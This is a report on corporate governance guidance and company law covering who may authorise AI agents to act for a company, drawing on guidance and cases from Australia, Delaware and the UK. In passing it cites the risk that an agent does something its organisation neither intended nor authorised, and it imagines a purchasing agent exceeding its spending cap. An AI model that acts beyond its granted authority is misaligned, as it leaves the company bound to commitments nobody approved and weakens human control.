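# Decision rights between boards, executives and autonomous AI systems in the corporate governance guidance of the 2020s

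## Background: decision rights, AI agents and the bodies that issue guidance

A decision right is the recognised power to make a given decision for a company, including the power to grant, limit or withdraw someone else's power to make it. Shareholders, directors, executives and staff each hold some of these rights. In the 2020s companies began to hand some work to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. An agent that orders parts or refunds a customer does something that used to require an authorised employee.

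Directors' institutes and the World Economic Forum, a Geneva organisation that brings companies together with governments and academics, have published guidance on AI since the start of the decade. Most of this guidance is voluntary, and much of it covers how a board should oversee AI in general, which is a separate question from what an agent may do in the company's name and who may authorise it.

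### How authority runs through a company

Shareholders own a company but seldom run it. Under the G20/OECD Principles of Corporate Governance, an international standard, shareholders can elect and remove directors and have a right to timely information about the business. The board guides strategy and risk policy, and it appoints and oversees the senior executives. The World Economic Forum's *Governance*, one module of a toolkit for boards, builds on those principles. The toolkit's introduction, *Empowering AI Leadership*, says that executives devise the strategies and carry out the work, while directors oversee management's decisions and their results. Company law sets the details, which vary by country.

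A board that meets every month or two cannot make every decision. It keeps a list of reserved matters, the decisions it does not pass to executives, which usually include appointing the chief executive and approving a merger. For the rest, it adopts a delegation of authority, a written scheme that sets out who below the board may decide what, and up to what limit.

Suppose a manufacturer lets a site manager spend up to $20,000 on a single purchase, a divisional head up to $250,000 and the chief executive up to $2 million, while anything larger goes to the board. The site manager can buy a $15,000 pump herself, but she needs the chief executive's approval for a $400,000 press. She cannot raise her own limit, and she cannot give her deputy a limit of $50,000, because she cannot delegate authority she does not have. The chief executive could cut her limit to $5,000 at any time.

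Cost is a convenient measure because it is easy to check, but it is a poor guide to what a new technology might do to a company. Kenny and Denzel, in *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, a summary of a report from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), point out that pilot projects often cost far less than the sum that would bring them before a board. The strategic, legal or reputational stakes may still be large.

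Several people can have a hand in one decision without holding the same power over it. The World Economic Forum's governance module has a key that separates seven roles. Applied to the $400,000 press, it might come out like this:

| Role | Meaning in the key | Who plays it for the press |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend | Proposes a course of action | The site manager |
| Counsel | Gives non-binding advice | The finance team, on leasing or buying |
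| Decide | Makes the decision | The divisional head, who picks the model and supplier |
| Approve | Approves the decision | The chief executive, since the price is above the division's limit |
| Execute | Carries out the decision | The purchasing department |
| Informed | Learns of the decision and its execution | The plant's safety officer |
| Oversight | Reviews approved decisions | A board committee |

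The difference between deciding and approving is easy to overlook. The chief executive can refuse the press that the divisional head proposes, but she probably doesn't see the four he rejected.

The key has no letter for accountability, the duty to answer for the result. Accountability stays with a person or body even when the work passes to someone else. If the press turns out to be useless, the chief executive answers to the board for it, even though she never saw the machine. The finance team may be criticised if it advised badly, but it does not answer for the purchase.

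The module's worksheet divides these roles among ethics boards, the board of directors and management. In the worksheet, an AI system is something people make decisions about. The introduction mentions systems that can "learn and independently make complex decisions", but the worksheet has no place to record that such a system now decides or executes anything.

### When software chooses its own steps

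Ordinary business software fits the scheme fairly easily. For example, the manufacturer's stock system might order 2,000 bolts from a named supplier whenever the count falls below 500. The software executes the order, but the manager who approved the rule made the decision months earlier, and anyone can look up the rule to see why the bolts were ordered. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), contrasts older software with AI. Developers of older software write explicit rules, so its behaviour is generally more predictable, even when the program is extremely complicated. Developers of AI systems instead train models on data, and no fixed rule determines every output.

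An agent told to keep a production line supplied with bolts as cheaply as possible might read the production forecast, compare three suppliers, write to one of them for a discount and split the order between the other two. Nobody chose those steps in advance. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that deploy agents, an agent is probably the right tool when people can describe the goal and the constraints clearly but not the steps. A fully scripted workflow is automation. The distinction does not depend on complexity, since a script can have hundreds of branches and an agent may run on quite simple logic.

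With AI agents, a manager's approval no longer covers the decision itself. She approves a goal, and the software later chooses the supplier. This is a problem for decision rights because the delegation of authority has rows for site managers and divisional heads but none for software. A key risk of agents, according to AICD, is that one does something its organisation neither intended nor authorised, whether because its instructions were unclear, it misread its goal or it made a mistake along the way.

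It helps to know roughly how such a system works. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper that preceded the playbook, describes three layers of software:

- The application layer takes in a request and applies the business's own rules and constraints to the output.
- The reasoning layer, often a large language model, generates the predictions, plans or text that the task needs.
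- The orchestration layer calls the tools and coordinates the steps.

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. It lets an agent check a calendar, retrieve emails or update a customer record. Typically, the model proposes a step, the orchestration software tries it on the company's systems and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step. Whether a step goes through depends on the permissions those systems give the agent's account, which are set separately from how freely the model may plan.

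Autonomy is therefore distinct from authority. The World Economic Forum's playbook defines autonomy as the degree to which an agent determines how to pursue an objective, sets its own sub-goals and acts without real-time human direction. Authority is the set of permissions the agent holds to read, write, execute, communicate or transact. A research agent with read-only access to the sales database has a great deal of autonomy and very little authority, because it can plan for an hour, run fifty queries and change its approach twice, but it can't alter the data. The bolt-ordering script is the reverse case, since it can't choose anything but can spend money every week.

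In *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, Larsen (2025) rates a robot vacuum cleaner as medium in autonomy and low in authority. A personal digital assistant that reads sensitive data across several platforms and acts for its user needs much more scrutiny. Larsen treats autonomy and authority as design choices that a company can make based on the agent's function and the risk, rather than as properties of the technology itself. The same agent can therefore work under different written authorisations depending on the workflow and its risk, as the World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026) states explicitly.

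The playbook's notion of authority ranges from technical permission through representational authority to decisional authority. A technical permission might be a login that lets an agent write to the ordering system. Representational authority is the power to act on the company's behalf, as when an agent emails a supplier in its name. Decisional authority is the power to make commitments that bind the company, and the playbook recognises it only where someone has explicitly granted it. In many companies, an IT team issues the logins while the board's delegation of authority governs the commitments, so an agent with the right login can place an order even if nobody entitled to authorise purchases has allowed it to. The playbook's foreword similarly reports that organisations understand what an agent can do but struggle to define what they should authorise it to do.

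The guidance differs in tone on how far an agent resembles an employee. Larsen recommends bringing one in with the same rigour as a new hire, while AICD says more bluntly that agents are IT systems, not employees or contractors. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the Forum's playbook calls its own comparison structural only, since an agent has no clear legal status, no moral responsibility and no reputation to lose. A site manager mostly stays under her $20,000 limit because she knows she can lose her job for overspending. An agent has no such deterrent, so the company has to build the restraint into its controls.

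### Who issues the guidance

A directors' institute is a professional body that trains company directors and publishes advice for them. AICD and NACD are the most prominent in this report. NACD (2025) says it represents more than 24,000 board members. The United Kingdom and New Zealand each have an Institute of Directors, and the South African institute is responsible for the King code, the country's code of corporate governance. Many such bodies cooperate through the Global Network of Director Institutes, which comprises 26 institutes and more than 150,000 directors and other governance professionals, according to its 2024–2025 research report on AI, *Governing in the age of disruption*.

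These institutes cannot make law, so their influence depends on who reads their guidance. Kenny and Denzel write that NACD's commission reports have helped set the standard for board practice and that investors and policymakers have used them, but Denzel sits on NACD's board and is not a neutral judge. AICD's 2026 guide opens with a foreword by Senator Tim Ayres, an Australian government minister, and states that it is general guidance, not legal advice.

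The World Economic Forum, by contrast, develops its agent reports through a working group on safe systems and technologies, using meetings, workshops and interviews. It produced the two most recent with Capgemini, a consultancy. Contributors to the 2026 playbook include people from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce, EY and PwC, along with academics from Carnegie Mellon, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, and a few civil-society researchers. Many of these firms sell agents or advice on installing them. The playbook on the whole favours adoption, as one would expect from such a group, but it also recommends simpler software where the steps are already known.

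The Forum's publications differ in authority. Its reports appear under its name with a disclaimer that the findings do not necessarily represent its views or those of all its members and partners. A signed article on its website, like Larsen's, gives only the author's views.

### The documents in order

The sequence begins with the World Economic Forum's toolkit for boards, *Empowering AI Leadership: An Oversight Toolkit for Boards of Directors*. More than 100 companies and technology experts worked on it over a year, according to the press release that announced it on 17 January 2020, *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit Helps Companies Protect Society and Their Business* (World Economic Forum, 2020). The toolkit's modules match the usual board committees, and each includes questions, tools and a suggested agenda. The Forum announced a companion toolkit for executives in January 2022 in *C-Suite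 Toolkit Helps Executives Navigate the Artificial Intelligence Landscape* (World Economic Forum, 2022).

The UK's IoD published a paper of 12 principles for boards in 2023 and has since replaced it with *AI Governance in the Boardroom*. In 2024, AICD published the first edition of its director's guide with the Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney. The same year, NACD released the report that Kenny and Denzel summarise, which covers technology in general, with AI as one part. The report is the work of NACD's Blue Ribbon Commission, a panel of directors, investors and specialists that the association appoints each year to study one subject. Also in 2024, the World Economic Forum published *Navigating the AI Frontier*, a white paper that explains what AI agents are and how they developed.

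NACD returned to the subject on 2 September 2025 with *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a shorter, practical report in its Director Essentials series, written with staff of the Data & Trust Alliance. The World Economic Forum published its second agent paper, on classifying and evaluating agents, on 27 November 2025 and completed the series with the playbook on 26 May 2026. The playbook is a working manual built around a written authorisation for each deployment, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). AICD published the second edition of the Australian guide, *A Director's Guide to AI Governance Version 2* (2026), on 29 June 2026. It includes a checklist for small companies and charities and a short summary.

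AICD was a partner in the Forum's 2020 toolkit, but no directors' institute is listed as a contributor to the 2026 playbook. The playbook is the Forum's most detailed work on what an agent may do, and it is meant for practitioners who work some way below the board, piloting, evaluating and deploying agents. The institutes' guides are for directors and cover agents as one part of AI oversight.

### How many companies use agents

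The best figures in this literature come from a survey that the Human Technology Institute ran in late 2025 among 419 directors, senior executives and other decision-makers. AICD reports that 32.5% of organisations had at least one use of agentic AI and a further 12.9% planned one, while 90% were using or planning to use AI of any kind, up from 64% in 2022. Agents were most common in IT and security (35.6%), marketing and sales (34.5%) and back-office work (31.6%). These last three percentages must refer to a smaller group than the full sample, since two of them exceed the share of organisations with any agent.

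"At least one use" is a low threshold for adoption. AICD's examples of agentic AI are Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, both programming tools, so a company whose developers use either one could count as an adopter even if no agent ever deals with customers or handles payments.

A 2026 report by the consultancy Deloitte, which AICD also cites, uses a stricter threshold and finds fewer companies that meet it. It found that 23% of businesses used agents to at least a moderate extent and expected the share to reach 74% within two years. Deloitte's count is independent of the Australian survey, though the firm advises on AI and helps to run a course on it for AICD. The forecast deserves less trust than the count. In November 2025 the World Economic Forum likewise reported that 82% of executives planned to adopt agents within one to three years, but executives can easily announce such plans without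 carrying them out.

Directors may also say their company has no AI agents when it does, because they don't know about them. Suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary business software, sometimes without clear disclosure, and staff use tools that nobody has approved. In the NACD survey that Sandlin and colleagues cite, only 21% of boards said they had audited where their company uses AI.

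## What directors cannot hand over to an AI system

Company law binds directors whether or not they follow the guidance. The statutes of Australia, Delaware and the United Kingdom specify who may be a director and what care directors owe the company, but their rules on boards do not mention AI agents. Lawyers have to work out the legal position of agents from these existing rules. Australia's statute covers delegation in the most detail of the three.

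### Powers and duties in Australia

Under section 198D of the Corporations Act 2001, directors may delegate any of their powers to a committee of directors, a single director, an employee or "any other person", unless the company's constitution provides otherwise. According to the official text on the Federal Register of Legislation (2023), the company must record the delegation in its minute book, and the delegate must follow the directors' directions. The delegate's use of a power is as effective as if the directors had used it themselves. For example, if a manufacturer's board authorises its chief executive to sign contracts worth up to $2 million, her signature on a $1.5 million contract has the same effect as a board resolution approving it.

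However, section 190 makes each director responsible for what the delegate does with the power, as if the directors had exercised it themselves. There is a defence, but it is demanding. The director must have believed on reasonable grounds, at all times, that the delegate would respect the duties that the Act and the constitution place on directors. The director must also have believed, in good faith and on reasonable grounds, that the delegate was reliable and competent to use the power, after making proper inquiries if the circumstances called for them. A director who heard that the chief executive had concealed losses the year before, and did not question her, would probably fail to establish the defence. In an article on company officers' reliance on others, Byrne dates the defence to 1999 and describes it as an attempt to help officers, who have to depend on other people's work.

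Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors to act with the care and diligence that a reasonable person would show in the same position at the same company. *The role of AI in corporate governance*, a commentary by the law firm Clayton Utz on a recent case about a casino company, describes this duty as personal and non-delegable. *Delegating board powers*, guidance from ORIC, the government office that regulates Indigenous corporations under a separate statute, takes a similar position. A board can delegate its powers to almost anyone, but the directors remain responsible for how the delegate uses them. The Corporations Act is slightly less strict because section 190 gives directors a defence.

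Section 199A also prohibits a company from exempting its officers from liabilities they owe it as officers. If the manufacturer's board resolved that no director would answer to the company for the purchasing agent's mistakes, the resolution would not protect the directors.

The business judgment rule in section 180 gives directors some room for honest error. A court treats them as having taken enough care over a decision if they made it in good faith for a proper purpose, had no material personal interest in it, informed themselves as far as they reasonably thought appropriate, and rationally believed it was in the company's best interests. A decision to let an AI agent issue refunds could qualify. Directors who never found out about the agent made no decision about it, so the rule probably would not protect them.

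### Whether an AI agent can be a delegate

Section 198D does not expressly stop a board from naming an AI agent as its delegate, but its wording counts against this. The list of delegates ends with "any other person", and the law counts human beings and companies as persons but not computer programs. Section 201B is narrower, allowing only an "individual" aged at least 18 to be a director. The Association of Corporate Counsel's *Directors' Duties in Australia* (2025) explains that this means a natural person, who must also consent in writing. Since Parliament chose a narrower word for directors, "person" in section 198D presumably includes a company, such as an outside payroll firm. Reading it to include the firm's software would be much harder to justify.

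The surrounding provisions are also written for a delegate who can owe duties. An engineer can configure an agent to follow the board's directions, but the agent has no legal obligation to follow them, and no court can penalise it if it doesn't. To rely on the defence in section 190, a director must reasonably believe both that the delegate is reliable and competent and that it will comply with directors' duties, which include acting in good faith and for a proper purpose. A director might reasonably believe that an agent is reliable and competent, but it is hard to see what grounds he could have for believing that software will comply with those duties.

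Legal writing on delegation supports this reading, although it was not written with AI in mind. Edelman, a judge of Australia's High Court writing as a scholar, describes in *Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations* (2023) how the law attributes to a company the acts of "natural persons" to whom it has delegated, and defines a delegate as "a person who acts for themself". *Delegations and Authorisations in the APS* (2019), a guide for the Australian Public Service by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, states that a government delegate also exercises a power by applying her own opinion, belief or state of mind. The public service is only an analogy, because a public official generally cannot direct her delegate's discretion, whereas section 198D expressly lets a board do so. Still, both accounts assume that a delegate can form her own judgment.

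If the argument is right, an agent can act only under the authority of a human or corporate delegate. The site manager with a $20,000 limit could use a purchasing agent capped at $5,000 an order, but not one capped at $50,000. The agent's orders would count as hers, so if one went badly wrong, a director relying on section 190 would have to show that he reasonably believed she was competent to use her purchasing power. A court might well ask whether that included competence to supervise the agent.

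If the board gave the agent its spending power directly, without a manager in between, the directors would have no delegate in the legal sense and, on this reading, no section 190 defence. A court could treat the agent's purchases as the directors' own acts and judge them by the ordinary duty of care.

Companies have let machines act for them for decades without worrying about section 198D of Australia's Corporations Act. Nobody thinks a board has delegated anything to a script that orders bolts under a rule a manager approved. But an AI agent that picks its own supplier has made a choice that no person made. Lawyers who call the agent a tool attribute that choice to a manager who never considered it. Calling it a delegate doesn't work either, because a delegate must be a person, and the Act has no category in between. The "tool" reading is still the safer one for a company to plan around,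 because it always leaves someone answerable.

It is settled that only a human can be appointed a director of an Australian company, and that directors answer for their delegates, subject to the defence. The statute's wording strongly implies, though it does not state, that software cannot be a delegate. AICD's *Rights of directors*, a short reference for board members, describes section 198D as letting directors delegate "to anyone", but this is a loose paraphrase of "any other person" and does little to weaken the inference.

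### Delaware and the United Kingdom

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141 of the state's General Corporation Law places a company's business under the management or direction of its board, and every director must be a natural person. The board may delegate many of its powers to a committee, but only directors can serve on one, so software cannot. The board cannot delegate some powers even to a committee, such as the power to change the bylaws.

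Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on information from officers, employees, board committees and properly chosen experts. As in Australia, these are people, but Delaware's list also includes the company's records, which may contain a great deal that no person wrote. A director who relied in good faith on an agent's log of the refunds it had paid might therefore be able to claim protection, though this too is an inference.

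The duty to monitor comes from the Delaware courts. In *Caremark* (1996), the Court of Chancery reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for bringing important information to them. Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the state's Supreme Court adopted a test under which directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or, having set one up, consciously fail to monitor it. Shareholders rarely win such claims because they must show bad faith, not just poor oversight. A board that let AI agents pay suppliers and arranged for no reporting would run a real risk of liability, but one with a mediocre monthly report probably would not. The duty concerns what the board hears about and gives no guidance on what an agent may decide.

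In the United Kingdom, a board's power to delegate usually comes from the company's articles. The government's model articles let directors delegate to "such person or committee" as they think fit and, if the directors so specify, let that person delegate further. The word "person" supports the same argument here as in Australia. If the manufacturer were a British company, its site manager could not pass her authority to a deputy without such permission, and a cautious lawyer would want the delegation to mention any AI agents she intended to run.

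The Companies Act 2006 adds two duties that bear on AI. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They may take advice, including from a computer, but may not simply vote as it recommends. The section exempts conduct authorised by the company's constitution, so in principle a company's articles could require the board to follow a system's recommendations on some subject. Even then, directors would owe reasonable care, skill and diligence under section 174, and they would find it difficult to exercise care over a recommendation they were bound to accept. The section 174 standard has a minimum that applies to every director and rises with a director's own expertise, so a former software engineer would find it harder than her colleagues to claim not to have known how an agent could fail.

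### Who is liable when an agent gets it wrong

AICD's position is that agents are IT systems, not employees or contractors. If an agent causes a customer a loss, the customer therefore has no employee or contractor to blame, and the claim falls on the company that used the agent and perhaps on the agent's supplier.

Australia has no separate AI statute to alter this. The government confirmed in December 2025 that it would rely on existing laws, though it left room for targeted reform. As AICD summarises them, those laws cover much of what an agent might do. A company that uses AI owes a duty of care to the people it affects and may be negligent if it does not take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Consumer law forbids misleading conduct in trade, and discrimination law applies to an unfair decision even when the unfairness comes from old data. From 10 December 2026, companies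 covered by the Privacy Act must also disclose in their privacy policies any use of personal information in certain automated decisions.

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for what its software tells a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to another page of the website, where the airline said that it did not apply the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected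 the argument. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision carries little weight as precedent because it came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and does not bind even the province's own courts. The case also leaves open what happens when an agent commits its company to something, since the chatbot only supplied information and could not issue a ticket or pay a refund. The tribunal's reasoning is still persuasive, because a company is plainly responsible for its website and it is difficult to see why the part that answers questions should be an exception.

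It would be hard to decide whether a company is bound by an AI agent's unauthorised purchase. Suppose a manufacturer's agent has an internal spending cap of $5,000 but misreads a forecast and orders 200,000 bolts instead of 2,000. The supplier, who has dealt with the same account for years, will say he was entitled to treat the order as genuine. Australia's Corporations Act sets out what outsiders may assume when they deal with a company and its officers, but an AI agent is not an officer. A court might treat the order as the act of the manager who ran the agent and then ask how much authority she appeared to have. The cap might not help the manufacturer much, since the supplier had no way of knowing about it.

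Directors are not automatically liable when their company is. A manufacturer may have to pay for bolts its AI agent bought even though nobody on the board did anything wrong. To recover from a director, a claimant would have to show that the director breached a duty of their own, perhaps by approving the agent without asking what it could buy. ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator, considers that the duty of care extends to the adoption, deployment and use of AI. AICD quotes ASIC's 2024 statement that directors should be aware of how their company uses AI, how far they themselves rely on AI-generated information, and what risks are reasonably foreseeable.

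### When directors use AI themselves

A director who relies on an AI system's summary of board papers may not have the same legal protection as one who relies on a colleague's briefing. Under section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act, a court presumes that a director's reliance on information was reasonable, unless someone proves otherwise, if the information came from an employee, a professional adviser, another director or officer, or a board committee. The section does not list AI systems. The director must also have relied on the information in good faith, assessed it independently, and had reasonable grounds to trust the competence of any employee or adviser who provided it.

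An AI system is not on the list. A director who relies on a chatbot's summary may still have acted reasonably, but she probably does not benefit from the presumption. She would have a better argument if the chief financial officer had used AI to draft a paper, checked it and put his name to it, because the information would then have come from an officer. In either case, she must make an independent assessment, which is difficult if she has read only the summary.

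An Australian judge took up the subject in 2026, in ASIC's case against eleven former directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment Group over their handling of gambling promoters and of the company's main bank. Star had let customers use China UnionPay cards to obtain money for gambling, which the card company prohibited, and had disguised this in statements to the bank. According to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), customers obtained more than $900 million with the cards from the bank's cash machines between 2013 and 2019. Two executives had already admitted breaches and received penalties in 2025.

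In March 2026, in *ASIC v Bekier* [2026] FCA 196, Justice Michael Lee found that Star Entertainment's former chief executive, Mathias Bekier, and former general counsel, Paula Martin, had breached their duty of care, including by failing to tell the board about misleading statements. He dismissed the case against the seven non-executive directors, and ASIC has confirmed that it will not appeal against that decision. On 17 June, in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Bekier to pay a $700,000 penalty and banned him from managing companies for six years, as Business News Australia's *Former Star Entertainment CEO Matt Bekier hit with six-year ban* reported. The court also disqualified and fined Martin, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*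 (2026).

AI came up because the directors had argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, particularly when critical papers arrived only minutes beforehand. Justice Lee cleared them but criticised this argument. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier & Ors* quotes the judgment that boards must "control the information they receive". If the papers are too long to digest, directors should send them back and ask for better ones.

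Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026), another law firm's commentary, sets out his remarks on whether AI might help. He saw considerable potential for AI to support directors, provided that the board discusses its use openly and adopts formal policies. But he said that analysing and understanding what management provides is a core function of the board, and that a summary does not replace careful reading. Directors should receive papers they can digest without AI. They cannot delegate the ethical reasoning and judgement behind a decision to a machine. In a passage that AICD quotes, he warned against "a quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-generated summaries.

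The judge's general remarks about AI do not bind other judges, because the outcome of the case did not depend on any director's use of it. Law firms have drawn slightly different lessons from the case. Ashurst thinks boards may find legitimate ways to use AI in carrying out their duties, especially when preparing and analysing long board packs. Maddocks sees no clear way for directors to do so and advises them to get legal advice first. Both agree that AI cannot replace genuine engagement with the papers. A director who reads everything and then asks a chatbot what she missed seems fairly safe under either view.

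The rule that directors cannot let an AI system decide for them is better explained by the personal nature of their duty than by the limits of current models. A director who let even an excellent model decide for her would fail to do her job, just as she would if she let a brilliant friend attend the meeting in her place. Maddocks suggests that the judge's remark about ethical judgement partly reflects how poorly current models reason, but that would be a poor basis for the rule because models keep improving.

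The law could also come to expect more use of AI. Maddocks notes that some academics believe directors have a positive duty to use it. Section 180 requires directors to act as a reasonable person would in the company's circumstances. This is speculation for now, but if most careful directors start using a good AI system to check board papers for inconsistencies, a court might one day ask why a particular director did not.

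AICD has turned the cautious view into four principles for boards:

- Directors should not treat AI summaries or analysis as a substitute for reviewing and questioning the board papers themselves.
- The company's AI register or risk framework should include use of AI by the board and its committees as well as by management.
- Directors should know enough about AI to recognise the strengths and weaknesses of the tools they might use, including bias, poor data, opacity and security risks.
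- Use of AI by directors should not undermine confidence in management or blur lines of accountability.

The last of these bears most directly on decision rights. Suppose a director asks a chatbot to recalculate the finance team's forecast, gets a different number and presses the board to act on it. The chatbot has no formal power, but its forecast has displaced the advice of the people whose job is to advise the board, and nobody in the room can take responsibility for its calculation.

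AICD also mentions that Telstra, an Australian telecommunications company, has developed its own agent to help directors analyse board packs. An in-house agent is easier to control than a director's personal chatbot account because the company can choose which documents it reads and record its answers. The agent needs little more than read access. But if it selects ten pages of 400 for directors to focus on, both the agent and whoever configured it have some influence over what the directors discuss.

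### How many boards use AI

AICD research in 2025 found that AI use in Australian boardrooms was cautious and limited, and consisted mostly of individual directors experimenting informally. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) gives more recent figures for the United States, from a survey of members of the Society for Corporate Governance, an American professional association. The respondents, mainly corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, answered in March and April 2026 for 92 public and 14 private companies. Not everyone answered every question.

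| Answer | Public companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| The company does not expressly support AI in board and committee work | 47% | 42% |
| Unsure whether the board or its committees had used AI for meeting-related activities in the past six months | 71% | 50% |
| No board-specific AI policy, guidance or governance practice | 51% | 73% |
| Expects human review, source validation or accuracy checks of AI output | 8% | 18% |

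In the survey, 71% of respondents did not know whether directors had used AI for tasks such as summarising papers or preparing questions for management. At mid-sized public companies, the figure was 85%. Corporate secretaries typically distribute the board papers and attend the meetings, so if they don't know, probably nobody in the company does. The survey therefore cannot measure how common the practice is, since it would miss a director who uses a chatbot on her own tablet.

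The private-company sample is too small to support strong conclusions. Only 11 private companies answered the question about policies, so the 73% without one is eight companies. The public-company sample is larger but still small compared with the roughly 1,600 entities that the association's members serve. Deloitte adds that some of the reported use may be by management preparing board papers, not by directors.

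The survey suggests that many boards fall short of what Justice Lee and AICD recommend. About half the public companies had no policy, and very few expected anyone to check the output. Larger companies were not always better prepared. Among those worth more than $10 billion, 41% had no specific measures against directors' use of unapproved AI tools, compared with 29% of mid-sized companies.

### AI systems with a place on the board

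A few companies have gone further and announced a boardroom role for an AI system. International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, introduced Aiden Insight in 2024 as a non-voting board observer. An observer attends meetings and can advise the board, as a consultant might, but decides nothing, so the role raises no great legal difficulty.

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in 2025 that its AI system, SKAI, would have a vote on the board. Whether that vote has any legal force depends on Kazakh company law and the rules that govern the fund. In Australia or Delaware it would have none, because only a natural person can be a director. A company there could still record the system's preference in the minutes, but a resolution would need enough votes from human directors to pass, and those directors would be accountable for the result.

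## Dividing AI decisions between the board and executives

Directors answer for what they delegate, so a board has to choose which AI decisions to keep and which to pass to executives. Company law leaves most of that choice to the company. The directors' institutes broadly agree that the board should set the direction and decide how much risk to accept, that executives should build and run the controls, and that the board should check that those controls work. The guidance is less consistent on who approves the AI policy and vague about who approves the governance framework.

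### AICD's operating model

The first edition of AICD's guide, in 2024, set out eight elements of AI governance for boards to work through. The AICD edition of 2026 replaces them with an operating model of four components, which the Human Technology Institute developed while advising organisations. Carney and Davis (2026), in *AI Governance Operating Model*, the institute's own account of the model, write that it builds on the eight elements and that each of them can be mapped to it. A rough mapping looks like this:

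| Component (2026) | What it covers | Closest elements (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Strategic direction; AI risk appetite and values; priorities and resources | The strategy part of "principles, policies and strategy" |
| Structure | Roles and accountabilities; decision-making and escalation; oversight and reporting | Roles and responsibilities; governance structures; monitoring, reporting and evaluation |
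| Practices | Legal compliance; risk management; policies and procedures | Principles and policies; practices, processes and controls |
| Enablers | Technology and infrastructure; AI literacy and culture; stakeholder engagement | People, skills and culture; supporting infrastructure; stakeholder engagement and impact assessment |

The most important change for decision rights is that the new model puts strategy and the risk appetite statement at the top and gives both to the board. In 2024, strategy shared an element with principles and policies, and the risk appetite statement appeared in a list of controls alongside impact assessments and contract templates. Carney and Davis reduce the board's task to deciding how AI can help the organisation achieve its objectives and how much risk it is willing to accept in the process. Executives can then drop a project that doesn't fit those decisions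 before spending much on it. A company can work on all four components at once, though Carney and Davis recommend starting with strategy.

AICD has also become more open to governing AI through existing structures. In 2024 it warned that IT risk frameworks were largely unsuited to AI because they assess officially approved systems at a single point in time and rely heavily on vendors' assurances. In 2026 it expected many organisations to manage AI risks within their existing risk frameworks, and said that some needed no dedicated AI body. These positions are compatible because a company-wide risk framework is broader than an IT one, but a director who read only the 2024 edition would probably be more inclined to create new structures for AI.

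### Who decides what

Executives propose AI strategy and the board decides on it. AICD wants the board to discuss the opportunities, develop an AI strategy with management where appropriate, and set a direction for management to implement. Management does the groundwork, including business cases, an estimate of the people and money required, and a stocktake of the company's existing AI and data. Carney and Davis add that the board doesn't need a separate AI strategy document. Telstra doesn't have one; it treats AI as part of its corporate strategy and requires each business unit to explain a proposed system's value, cost and risks, and whether AI is the right tool.

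NACD's 2024 commission on technology recommended that companies set out who has authority over technology decisions on the board and who has it among managers. This recommendation applies to every decision in this section. Spending limits alone are not enough to divide that authority, because a risky pilot may be cheap.

The AI risk appetite is the board's statement of how much and what kinds of risk the company will accept from AI. AICD is slightly inconsistent about who writes it. In one passage the board establishes the appetite with management, and in another the board discusses its own appetite and communicates it to management. Carney and Davis say plainly that the board sets it. In practice executives will usually write the first draft, and the board has to be willing to change it. The appetite can vary by technology and by who is affected, so a manufacturer might accept more errors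 from a tool that drafts internal reports than from one that talks to customers. The board also states the company's values for AI, such as fairness and transparency, and executives turn the appetite and values into rules for staff. To do this well, a board needs to know what AI the company already uses, and few boards in the survey cited in NACD's 2025 guide had checked.

A governance framework records how the company approves AI systems, manages their risks and reports on them. Management drafts it. AICD gives the job of establishing the framework to the senior executive accountable for AI, and Carney and Davis say the board should ask management to develop the governance that the strategy needs. Neither explicitly says that the board must approve the result. It probably should, because the framework determines which later decisions never reach the board. Executives who approved their own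 framework would be setting the limits of their own authority. The delegation of authority prevents a site manager from doing the same with her spending limit.

Executives mostly make the decisions about individual high-risk systems. A business unit proposes the system, a management body or senior executive approves it, and the board learns of it through reporting. AICD suggests that directors ask whether management has an effective structure for making such decisions, which implies that directors don't normally make them. The board has a larger role in some companies. Spink and Davis (2025), in *Designing AI Governance Structures*, another report from the Human Technology Institute, note that companies often escalate high-risk cases to senior decision-makers or the board. They recommend explicit triggers for escalation, such as the potential for serious harm to customers, the use of sensitive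 data and the automation of significant decisions.

The UK's Institute of Directors called in its 2023 principles for a diverse, cross-functional ethics committee with the power to veto. A veto is narrower than a power to approve, because the committee can stop a project but cannot launch one itself. It still limits the chief executive's authority, so the board would need to back the committee when it used the veto. Spink and Davis also list a veto among the powers a company might give its AI body, but leave the choice to the company.

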